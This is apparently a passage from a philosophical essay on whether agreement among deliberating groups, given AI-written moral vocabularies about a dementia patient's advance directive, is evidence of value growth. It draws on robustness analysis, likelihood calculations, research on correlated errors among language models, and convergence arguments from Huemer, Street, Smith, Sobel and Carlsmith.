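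Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, points out that Brown's experiments were far from independent. They had most things in common, so a fault in one could easily have been repeated in the next. They were still good evidence because each ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. For example, ground stone moved just as pollen did, which ruled out a vital force as the cause.

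On Schupbach's account, a new method supports an explanation if that explanation makes the result nearly certain and a rival makes it nearly impossible. How much support the explanation gains depends mainly on how credible the rival was. Suppose we give our favoured explanation a probability of 40 per cent, its rival 40 per cent, and everything else 20 per cent. If a new experiment rules out only the rival, the favoured explanation rises to 40/60, or 67 per cent. If the rival had started at 5 per cent, the favoured explanation would have risen from 40 per cent to only 40/95, or 42 per cent.

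Harris argues in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) that this account has limits when the different methods are models. The proposed test is closer to Brown's case because its groups are real people who might not reach V.

### Changing the vocabulary

The most obvious rival explanation of V is that the parties vocabulary produced it. If groups with the continuity vocabulary also reach V, the parties vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. A critic could answer that both vocabularies produced V by encouraging people to think of Ruth as two selves. The care vocabulary doesn't divide her, so if the care groups also reach V, the critic needs another explanation. If groups in the human-vocabulary and no-AI arms also reach V, that counts against further rival explanations, such as a slant shared by all AI systems.

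If Schupbach is right, the number of suppliers matters less than how they differ. Adding another company's AI system whose vocabulary is also based on contracts would help if we suspected that the first company's system was slanted, but it would not show whether the language of contracts was responsible for the agreement.

Disagreement between the arms is useful too. If only the groups with the parties vocabulary reach V, we should suspect that V is an artefact of that vocabulary. Biologists reasoned similarly about the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure seen in early electron micrographs of bacteria. They concluded that it was an artefact when they found that its appearance depended on how they prepared the sample.

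The comparison with Brown is imperfect because ground stone would not have moved by luck, whereas a group choosing between two verdicts can easily reach V for no good reason. A new arm that reaches V therefore only makes the rival explanation less likely, and we need to calculate by how much.

### How much three agreeing arms add

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that if V reflects value growth, each arm has a probability of 0.8 of reaching it. If V does not reflect growth, each arm has a probability of 0.5, as with a coin toss. Suppose also that the arms are independent in both cases, so that one arm's verdict doesn't affect another's. The probability that all three arms reach V is then:

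- if V reflects growth: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- if V does not reflect growth: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.1. This agreement is therefore about four times as likely if V reflects growth as if it doesn't.

All three arms are about four times as likely to reach V if it reflects growth as if it doesn't, but the probability that V reflects growth also depends on how plausible that was beforehand. All three would reach V in about 512 of 1,000 tests in which it reflects growth and about 125 of 1,000 in which it doesn't. Someone who started at 50 per cent should therefore now be about 80 per cent confident, because 512 of the 637 tests with this result involve growth. A sceptic who started at 20 per cent would expect four tests without growth for every test with it. She should compare 512 with 500 (four times 125) and end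 up at about 51 per cent.

The same assumptions also tell us what to make of a split result.

| AI arms that reach V | Probability if V reflects growth | Probability if it does not | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 6% |

Each arm that reaches V multiplies the ratio by 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and each arm that rejects it multiplies the ratio by 0.4 (0.2/0.5). On these numbers, two arms out of three reaching V would give a ratio of about 1.02, which is almost no support for V. Five out of five would give about 10.5.

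Anyone who uses this calculation has to say in advance that V is the verdict they expect growth to produce. If they would also have accepted the opposite verdict as growth, they should count agreement on either verdict. The probabilities then become 0.52 and 0.25, and the ratio falls to about 2.1.

The figure of 0.125 also needs a defence, since it would be higher if something pushed all the arms the same way. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) gives some support for a low figure. It reports simulations of a community of agents trying to bring their principles into line with their intuitions about cases. An agent whose principle clashed with an intuition could ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the principle, or apply it more loosely. The agents tended to drift apart, and could do so even when they shared a great deal, such as the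 same starting principles. So careful reflection doesn't automatically bring people together, and their agreement needs explaining when it does occur.

However, in the same paper, Baumgaertner and Lassiter caution that agents may end up agreeing only because they made similar choices along the way, in which case their agreement would be little evidence about the subject they were thinking about. They also suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because their members influence one another. Such influence could explain agreement within a group in the proposed test, but it is a poor explanation for agreement between arms whose members never meet.

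### Why growth might lead to the same verdict

The calculation assumes that people whose values improve will tend to reach the same verdict. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) thinks they will, because some values are objectively correct and people can gradually work out which. He cites historical changes as evidence. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are today. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Attitudes to torture, conquest and the status of women have moved in the same liberal direction, towards treating people as moral equals and opposing needless violence.

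Huemer argues that these changes are not random drift because they fit together into one ethical outlook, have continued for centuries, and have affected nearly every society. He adds that they came too quickly for genetic evolution to explain. He compares ethics with science, where early societies told very different stories about the origin of the Earth, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree about it.

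He also describes how such progress could happen without anyone being especially wise. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. They persuade others, and the next generation starts from a better position. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists too. If values improve this way, there is some reason to expect different groups to improve in the same direction, because the correct answer is the same for all of them even though their biases may differ.

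The Slate Star Codex post *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) mocks this reasoning in a dialogue. One character says that almost nobody used to wear ties and lots of people do now, so ties must be the objectively correct fashion choice. The other asks whether it would be much stronger evidence if a dozen civilizations had independently converged on ties. The first replies that a dozen civilizations *have* converged on ties, leaving out the word "independently". Countries trade with, conquer and copy one another, so their agreement on values isn't independent either. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas has offered a different explanation of the liberal trend, based on self-interest, but Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that this explanation has a gap.

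In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan is willing to grant that moral views have converged, but replies that this supports Huemer only if people changed their minds for good reasons. People also give way because a speaker is skilled or because they are afraid to stand out. In one well-known experiment, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only seemed to move. Their individual reports differed widely, but grew closer once they had to describe the movement in front of a group.

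A parallel test can rule out some other causes of agreement better than history can. A gifted speaker who wins over one group cannot sway dozens of others in separate rooms. Fear of standing out is harder to rule out. If most participants lean towards V before they start, timid minorities in every arm may go along with the majority, and the arms will agree without anyone having learned anything. Researchers could at least detect such a lean from the private answers participants give at the start.

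Other versions of the view don't depend on there being moral facts to discover. Lukas Gloor made the case briefly in a comment on Wei Dai's post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, like the sides of a bowl from which a marble always rolls to the bottom. Gloor writes that he knows of no way to locate someone's "true values" except as the values in the broad basin that people reach when they reflect in the way they would most endorse. If there is no such basin, he thinks, the phrase "true values" has no definite meaning. On this account, giving people different vocabularies means starting their reflection from different points.

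Gloor notes that we can't copy a person and run their reflection several times, so he suggests holding retreats for moral reflection instead. Researchers would state their hypotheses and survey participants in detail beforehand, then check whether clusters in the survey answers were correlated with particular conclusions. If people's conclusions depended heavily on their starting cluster, that would count against a single broad basin. The retreats would compare people who already differ, whereas the proposed test assigns the difference at random, which makes it easier to tell what caused a disagreement. But the retreats would probably allow far more time for reflection, and an afternoon might be too short to detect a basin.

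In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restates a stronger claim that he first made in 1994. He argues that something is desirable in itself only if everyone would want it once their desires were beyond reasoned criticism. Roughly, this means that their desires are coherent and that they are not mistaken about how to get what they want. The claim covers every possible agent, because agreement among actual people could be an accident.

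Smith originally expected such agreement because he thought moral argument would gradually bring careful people together. He now accepts that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises thoroughly and reject them. One becomes a utilitarian, and the other grounds morality in a kind of contract. We can't say which of them reasoned badly without already knowing which conclusion is right.

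Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent dependably does what he has most reason to do, whatever the circumstances. He can't be dependable if other people, or his own earlier self, might get in the way. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would want everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. This argument doesn't resolve Ruth's case. It seems to favour V because her instructions would stop her later self from getting what she wants, but the later Ruth would also be frustrating something that the earlier Ruth wanted.

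Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, uses a borrowed distinction between tastes and ideals to explain why full agreement of this kind would be so demanding. Disliking spinach is a taste, because someone who dislikes it will usually be happy to eat it if he comes to like it. Someone who opposes cruelty has an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he later wants to be. Sobel argues that Smith needs rational people to agree both on their ideals and on which of their preferences are ideals. Ruth's instructions express an ideal, since she wrote them for a time when she might want something else. A group that reaches V may simply be treating her wish as a taste.

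Smith had pointed to past moral arguments that ended in agreement, but the people involved often shared a moral vocabulary, and with it a good deal of moral agreement. Sobel says he would be persuaded by cases in which people with very different desires, vocabularies and moral educations came to agree for good reasons. The proposed test would partly meet this standard because it deliberately varies vocabulary, but its participants would still have much the same upbringing.

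### Does agreement make values better?

Huemer treats agreement only as evidence that a moral view is correct. Matching readings from several thermometers are evidence of the temperature in the same way, but they can all be wrong. On his view, slavery was wrong even when nearly everyone accepted it, and a world that agreed to bring it back would be mistaken.

Gloor, and Smith in his 1994 claim, connect agreement more closely to correctness, because they hold that where reflection leads is part of what makes some values the right ones. But they mean the agreement people would reach under very good conditions, which in Smith's case no real person meets. Neither thinks that agreement among a few dozen groups can make V correct. Sobel notes that if actual agreement were enough, "we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". So on all of these accounts, agreement in a real test is at most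 evidence. For Huemer it is evidence of a moral truth, and for Gloor and Smith it is evidence of where better reflection would lead.

The difference matters more when the groups disagree. Huemer could conclude that at least some of the groups are wrong and should keep thinking. Gloor would have to consider that people may have no true values to find on this question. On Sobel's reading, Smith's 1994 claim implies that if ideal agents did not converge, nobody would have any reason to do anything, even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously.

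### Agreement on a vague or unimportant answer

Groups can always agree if the answer is vague enough. Every group might conclude that doctors should give weight both to Ruth's instructions and to her present wishes, and still disagree about whether to treat her pneumonia. Sobel makes a similar point about desires. Two people may both want to hear a particular Rolling Stones album played very loud, or they may share only a desire to listen to music. Agreement this general is nearly always available, so someone determined to find convergence could fall back on it whenever a disagreement appeared.

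Agreement on a vague answer is weak evidence of value growth because groups are likely to accept such an answer whether or not it reflects growth. Suppose each group would accept it with a probability of 0.99 if it reflects growth and 0.95 if it does not. Agreement among three groups then gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.13 in favor of growth. Agreement is also weak evidence when the stakes are low, because people who don't much care about a question may accept the first reasonable suggestion.

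People who hold this view can reply that the question must allow sharp disagreement and that the organisers must fix the level of detail in advance. "Should the doctors give Ruth antibiotics?" is better than "What matters in Ruth's case?", because the answer must be yes or no and both answers have serious drawbacks. Asking several such questions is better still. If groups were only guessing, three arms would give the same answer to one yes-or-no question a quarter of the time, but would match on all of four unrelated questions only once in 256 times. Answers about similar patients tend to go together, so the real figure would lie between these two. The organisers could bring it closer to 1 in 256 by choosing patients who differ more, such as one who is happy but recognises nobody and another who recognises everyone but is miserable.

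## The view that agreement mostly shows shared causes

The likelihood ratio of 4.1 for three agreeing arms depends on the arms being independent. People who hold the second view doubt that arms are ever independent when the groups get their concepts from AI systems. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes the general worry that AI systems with a common training heritage may confirm one another's answers because they are "the same agent wearing different labels". On this view, agreement on V mainly shows that something influenced all the groups, and we should find out what it was before we give V any credit.

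### Where a shared pull could come from

The AI systems may be too alike. Developers train them on overlapping text and then adjust them by similar methods, usually by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. If that text favours a dementia patient's present wishes over her old instructions, three systems could write vocabularies that look very different but all lean towards V.

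Suppliers with nothing in common could still exploit the same human weaknesses. People respond more strongly to someone they can picture, and the later Ruth is in front of the nurse asking for help, while the woman who signed the instructions is present only through her signature. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found in *Sympathy and Callousness* that people gave more money to one named hungry girl than to a cause described with statistics about millions. Treating Ruth also spares the group some guilt. A group that already wants to treat her only needs a respectable reason, and "absent party", "carry-over" and "entrusted wish" each provide one. A vocabulary written by people could provide one just as well.

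The organisers are another common influence. They decided that Ruth would enjoy the garden and the radio, when they could have described her as frightened and in pain. They chose pneumonia, which antibiotics often cure, and they wrote the factsheet that every group reads. These choices are the same in every arm, so random assignment doesn't remove their influence, and they could still be the cause if all five arms agreed. One remedy would be to have a second team, who expect the opposite verdict, write their own version of the case.

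### How alike AI systems are

Most of the evidence concerns the AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models. It looked at questions that two models both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. The data from one leaderboard, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

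Using models from different companies helps less than organisers might hope. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. More accurate models had more correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so organisers who pick the three most accurate systems may end up with some of the most similar ones.

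Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the models had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were probably poor candidates, but we can't tell how many from the agreement between models.

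Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) take up that problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, a later paper that shares a co-author with this one. They point out that two unrelated models may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, the extra correlation shrank considerably and for some pairs became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the models looked unrelated because their shared mistakes raised the difficulty estimates. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that some real similarity remains on the second leaderboard, where models cluster by developer and model family, and that the Helm data can't settle the matter.

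Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any amount of agreement. Supporters of V can always say that the groups agreed because the answer was obvious, and opponents can always suggest one more common influence. The organisers should therefore state in advance which influences they will count as a shared pull.

The similarity between models also has limits. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that their behavior fell between complete uniformity and wide variation. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the prompt produced some variety even within one model. However, writing a vocabulary is more open-ended than prediction, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models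 from different families give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests.

### The effective number of suppliers

There is a standard formula for how much a set of related sources is worth. Suppose N sources have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the sources' average is then σ²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. The average of n independent sources would have variance σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

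n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives a value of r for three AI systems from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. With N = 3 and r = 0.77, the formula gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2, so using three suppliers would be worth little more than using one.

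However, this value of r is probably misleading. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and all three models face the same outcome. If half the answers are yes and two forecasters guess independently, with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. This is because every yes makes both guesses too low and every no makes both too high. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

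In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers that differed from the majority view of 100 people counted as errors. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. To test whether difficulty explained the overlap, Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it, then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept only the correlation due to difficulty, which was 0.06, so difficulty, at least as people experience it, explains little of the overlap.

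The three most correlated pairs in this study all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of independent votes to 1.9. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of items, but the estimate assumes that people are interchangeable, which may make them look more independent than they are.

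| Correlation (r) | 3 suppliers | 5 suppliers | 9 suppliers | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | at most 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | at most 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | at most 1.3 |

The last column is 1/r, which the effective number can never exceed. A sixth AI arm would therefore add very little unless its supplier was unlike the others. Copies of the same system add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of all ten was slightly less accurate than one copy alone. The paper attributes this to the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, which nearly all commercial systems go through.

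These correlations need not match the correlation between the systems' influences on people's values. Two systems that make the same mistakes about elections could still supply concepts that push people in opposite directions, while two with unrelated forecasting errors could both push people towards V because both learned that helpful assistants side with whoever is asking for help. The groups' own thinking might also weaken or strengthen a lean that the vocabularies share. To measure influence, researchers have to measure people's values before and after, as Rahman and colleagues did with three systems.

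### The same calculation with a shared pull

A shared pull changes one part of the earlier calculation. If V reflects growth, the probability that all three arms reach it is still 0.512. If V doesn't reflect growth, the three arms now move together, to V with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise to the opposite verdict. This raises the probability that all three reach V without growth from 0.125 to 0.5, and lowers the likelihood ratio from 4.1 to 0.512/0.5, or about 1.02. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that V reflects growth should be about 51 per cent confident after all three arms reach it.

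A pull that strong is an extreme case. The table below assumes that, without growth, the arms sometimes move together and otherwise have their verdicts set by separate coin tosses. The probability that they move together then equals the correlation between any two arms' verdicts. The middle rows use the two correlations above for scale, although neither measures influence on values.

| Probability that the arms move together without growth | Probability that all three reach V without growth | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
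|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 0.39 | 0.271 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 0.77 | 0.414 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 51% |

A defender of V could fairly object that these figures are biased against growth, because they require growth to succeed separately in three arms while the pull has to succeed only once. On the fairer assumption that the arms move together in both cases, the ratio would be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 however many arms there were, so even then the second and third suppliers would add nothing to what a single arm provides.

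The direction of the pull also matters, so the outsiders' guesses about the vocabularies are useful. If the guesses showed that any pull would favour V, the probability of agreement without growth could be close to 1. The ratio would then fall to about 0.5, and agreement on V would count slightly against growth.

### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have a similar dispute about what agreement among their models shows. Research groups often borrow code from one another. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models closely resembled their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other groups' models. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated that 24 models were equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

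Philosophers disagree about how much evidence agreement among climate models provides. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, argues that agreement among today's models gives little reason by itself for extra confidence in a prediction, because nobody has shown that the models would be unlikely to agree if they were wrong. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, is more optimistic. The models share a core, which includes the warming effect of greenhouse gases, but differ in many other assumptions. Since physics and observation support the core separately, Lloyd thinks agreement among the models supports it further.

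The disagreement is largely about whether the part that models share is sound. Climate scientists can often check. For example, many models produce a second band of heavy rain over the Pacific, south of the equator, and scientists know from rainfall records that this is a shared error. The organisers of a values test have no such record to compare V with, but they can still follow Lloyd's example by identifying what the vocabularies have in common and asking whether there are good reasons to accept it. In Ruth's case, all three vocabularies allow her present request to count for something against her signature. If that assumption is reasonable, it is no objection to V that the suppliers share it. But then the support for V comes mostly from the reasons for the assumption rather than from the number of arms that agreed.

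### Street's argument that people share a pull too

Even if the organisers removed every trace of AI and all the groups still agreed, their agreement might only reflect a common origin. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, by the philosopher Sharon Street (2006), gives the best-known argument for this. Nearly everyone thinks there is reason to avoid pain, to help those who have helped us, and to look after our own children before other people's. People with these attitudes tended to leave more descendants, so natural selection would have favoured the attitudes whether or not they were correct. If we had evolved more like lions, Street suggests, males might have felt they ought to kill other males' offspring, and presumably they would have agreed with one another about that too.

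Street's dilemma is for people who, like Huemer, believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they say that selection had no connection with those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had given us accurate values, like reaching Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If they say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, they have to explain why recognising them helped anyone to survive, when there is a simpler explanation that doesn't mention moral truth, namely that parents who care for their children have more surviving children. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because people test each value against their other values, and selection influenced those too.

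The no-AI arm can't control for this, since its members have the same ancestors as everyone else. An urge to help a vulnerable person who asks for help is also the kind of response that selection might have favoured, so Street's argument gives us some reason to distrust verdict V.

Huemer points out that liberal values spread too fast for genetic evolution to explain. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution fixed our values in detail, but it is weaker against the suggestion that the same human nature responds in similar ways to similar new conditions, such as greater wealth and safety.

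Street's argument does not count against other accounts of growth. She concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it, not that nothing is valuable. Gloor could accept this, because on his account a person's true values are the ones their own best reflection leads to, even if evolution gave them their starting point. He would still worry about AI systems influencing the reflection itself, since that could lead the person to values they would not otherwise have reached.

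### The reply that AI systems track the same world

A more favourable explanation of why AI systems are alike is that they have learned about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that as models grow and improve, their internal representations approach an ideal one that reflects the true statistical structure of the world. This would happen even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains the three reasons Huh and colleagues gave for expecting this: models that must solve many tasks have fewer workable representations to choose from, larger models are more likely to find a common one, and training favours simple solutions.

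If the hypothesis is right, similarity between suppliers might be a sign of accuracy rather than a defect. But it can't explain the results on correlated errors, since accuracy can't be the reason two models give the same wrong answer.

The hypothesis has had mixed results in tests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when two models are unrelated, because wider models have more dimensions in which to match by chance and deeper ones have more layers to search for the best match. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer corresponded to the other's. After correction, the growing similarity in overall structure largely disappeared, but models still matched in which items were close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in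 *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the overall trend because of how it treats the search for the best-matching layers, so they regard the question of overall similarity as open.

Researchers agree even less about what the models are approaching. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations are becoming alike "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they have in common. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models were more similar (0.86) than trained ones (0.61), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their common design. That comparison is not decisive, because it used one of the measures that chance inflates. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped words on related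 topics together, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different. We would expect this result more if most of the models had learned which words appear together than if they had learned what the words mean.

### Does the reply carry over to values?

The reply works best for facts because the facts help cause the data. A cat causes both the photograph of it and the caption, so models that learn from either can learn something about cats. Text about values reflects what its writers believed, wanted to be seen to believe, or thought worth arguing about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models approach a common statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For values, that would be a model of what people write.

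Whether this is good enough depends on the account of growth. Huemer could say that moral truth influences what people write, so models pick it up indirectly. But Street disputes the link between moral truth and human opinion, and agreement among three models that learned from the same human opinions can't strengthen the case for that link. Gloor is in a better position because he needs only facts about where people's reflection leads, and human writing contains some evidence about that, though it also contains a great deal that people wrote without much reflection.

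The studies of models' own values fit the modest reading fairly well. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave five American and five Chinese models dilemmas from 3,000 Reddit posts and counted how often each model chose actions that expressed each of ten values. The models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair. Correlations among 47 Americans ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, although each person answered only about 107 questions, so some of that spread is noise. The models' average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average. Models that had learned to reproduce the typical person's priorities would give this result, whether or not those priorities were good.

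In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked models from six developers to rate how wrong various acts were, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models were harsher than the Americans about cruelty and unfairness and more lenient about disloyalty and disobedience. In general, a developer's more capable models were further from the sample's average. This may be because more capable models judge moral questions better than most people do, as a believer in moral truth such as Huemer would hope, or because companies train their best models hardest to avoid giving offence. Kirgis says that his data can't show which stage of training is responsible.

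Models also differ considerably when legitimate values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of twelve models on over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. The requests were designed to provoke disagreement, as good questions for the proposed test would be. These differences make it less likely that shared causes fully determine the models' answers. They also make it harder to argue that capable models are all approaching the same moral truth, since the differences follow company lines.

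A model trained only on writing from a society that accepted slavery would provide a more direct test. If it became more critical of slavery as it became more capable, without its developers training it to, that would be some evidence that models can move beyond the values in their training text. If it instead became better at defending slavery, it would seem much more likely that today's models are similar because they got their values from a common source.

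## The view that growth should be judged by how people changed, not by whether they agree

The argument over shared causes is about how to interpret agreement, but some philosophers doubt that we should measure agreement at all. They would look at how each group got from its first answer to its last, and ask whether its members noticed a mistake, came to understand something better, or only learned a new way of talking. By that standard, two groups could reach opposite verdicts about Ruth and both have improved.

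They could also agree without having learned much. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives an example. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church in the 19th century, until the US federal government put the Church under intense pressure to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. They now agree with the rest of the country, but we can learn little from that agreement about whether a good reason persuaded anyone.

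### Which way of reflecting counts

Many philosophers define what is good for a person as what she would want under better conditions. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, describes a common version in which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in thought and in imagination, her situation and the lives open to her. If there were one correct way to improve the conditions for her reflection, good reflection would have a definite end point, and groups that reflected well would have something to agree on.

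The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is attracted to this kind of view but doubts that there is one correct way for people to grow. He imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers gave it the goal of making paperclips. They could make Clippy smarter and better informed while checking that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such preset goal. Their desires, beliefs and habits are tangled together and often conflict. Philosophers imagine an ideal version of a person to get definite values out of this tangle, so there are no definite values beforehand to check the procedure against.

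One of his examples is close to the proposed test. Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would turn you into one too. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If you read it, you will think it opened your eyes, but if you don't, you will still consider it a kind of brainwashing. Should the ideal version of you have read it? A glossary that reliably moves people towards V raises the same question.

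The facts alone may not settle which procedure has authority. Carlsmith points out that someone who learned every relevant fact might still end up with different values depending on the order in which she learned them. She would also still have to choose between the things she wants. Ruth could know exactly what her life with dementia will be like and still be torn between avoiding it and living it.

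Another option is to judge ways of reflecting by each person's own opinions about reflection. Someone who trusts slow discussion more than sudden feeling would get slow discussion. But many people have no settled opinion about this, and those who do could never be mistaken, since their opinion would be the only standard. We could appeal instead to the opinion they would have after reflecting well, but then we need to know what reflecting well is, which was the original question. Carlsmith adds that almost any procedure can pass a test of this kind. If brainwashing gave someone new values, it could easily leave her grateful for the brainwashing too.

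He concludes that our imagined better selves are advisers, and that each of us has to decide which to listen to. He doesn't think this makes everything permitted. His possible better selves might disagree about a lot and still all refuse to spend their lives eating bricks. Similarly, groups that disagree about treating Ruth's pneumonia might all refuse to leave her in pain, and the organisers could report that shared refusal even if there was no shared verdict.

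The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should want to improve those desires first. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for it to match, but if the watch's reading determined the correct time, there would be nothing to improve. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that better conditions give a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream should cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them, even though only her own taste determines which is her favourite.

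This gives the organisers a reason to prefer some ways of deliberating to others. A group that has spent a morning with people who have dementia knows more about Ruth's later life than a group that has only read a factsheet. But the reply is less useful when two groups have equally accurate descriptions and react to them differently.

### The same facts in different words

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed one of the more detailed procedures for improving desires. A person repeatedly pictures the facts relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and when they matter. A smoker, for example, might picture a diseased lung each time she reaches for a cigarette. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't a clinical treatment, and he considered a desire rational if it would survive the process.

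Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can move a person differently when put in different terms. If that is right, Brandt's procedure has no single result, because the desires that survive it depend partly on the facts and partly on who chose the words.

In the proposed test, AI suppliers would choose the words. When Ruth asks the nurse to make her better, she is, in the parties vocabulary, a successor asking for treatment that the signer refused. In the continuity vocabulary, she is a woman who has kept some of her threads, lost others, and wants to get well. In the care vocabulary, she is a mother asking for help while her keepers hold a wish she entrusted to them. All three descriptions fit the facts. If one makes a group think mainly of the request and another makes a group think mainly of the wish, the groups may reach different conclusions even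 though neither believed anything false or reasoned badly, and more facts won't make them agree.

Someone who favours measuring agreement could reply that each group should hear all the descriptions before it decides. That would help if the order of the descriptions made no difference, which the swap phase can check. If it did, the organisers would have to say which order was right, and they would face Carlsmith's problem again.

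### Whether we should expect reflection to converge

Gloor, who linked a person's true values to a broad basin that reflection leads into, also considers what follows if some people have no such basin. He calls a person's values under-defined if nothing in her beliefs or psychology determines a single set of values as hers. One sign would be that she reached different conclusions each time she repeated the same reflection.

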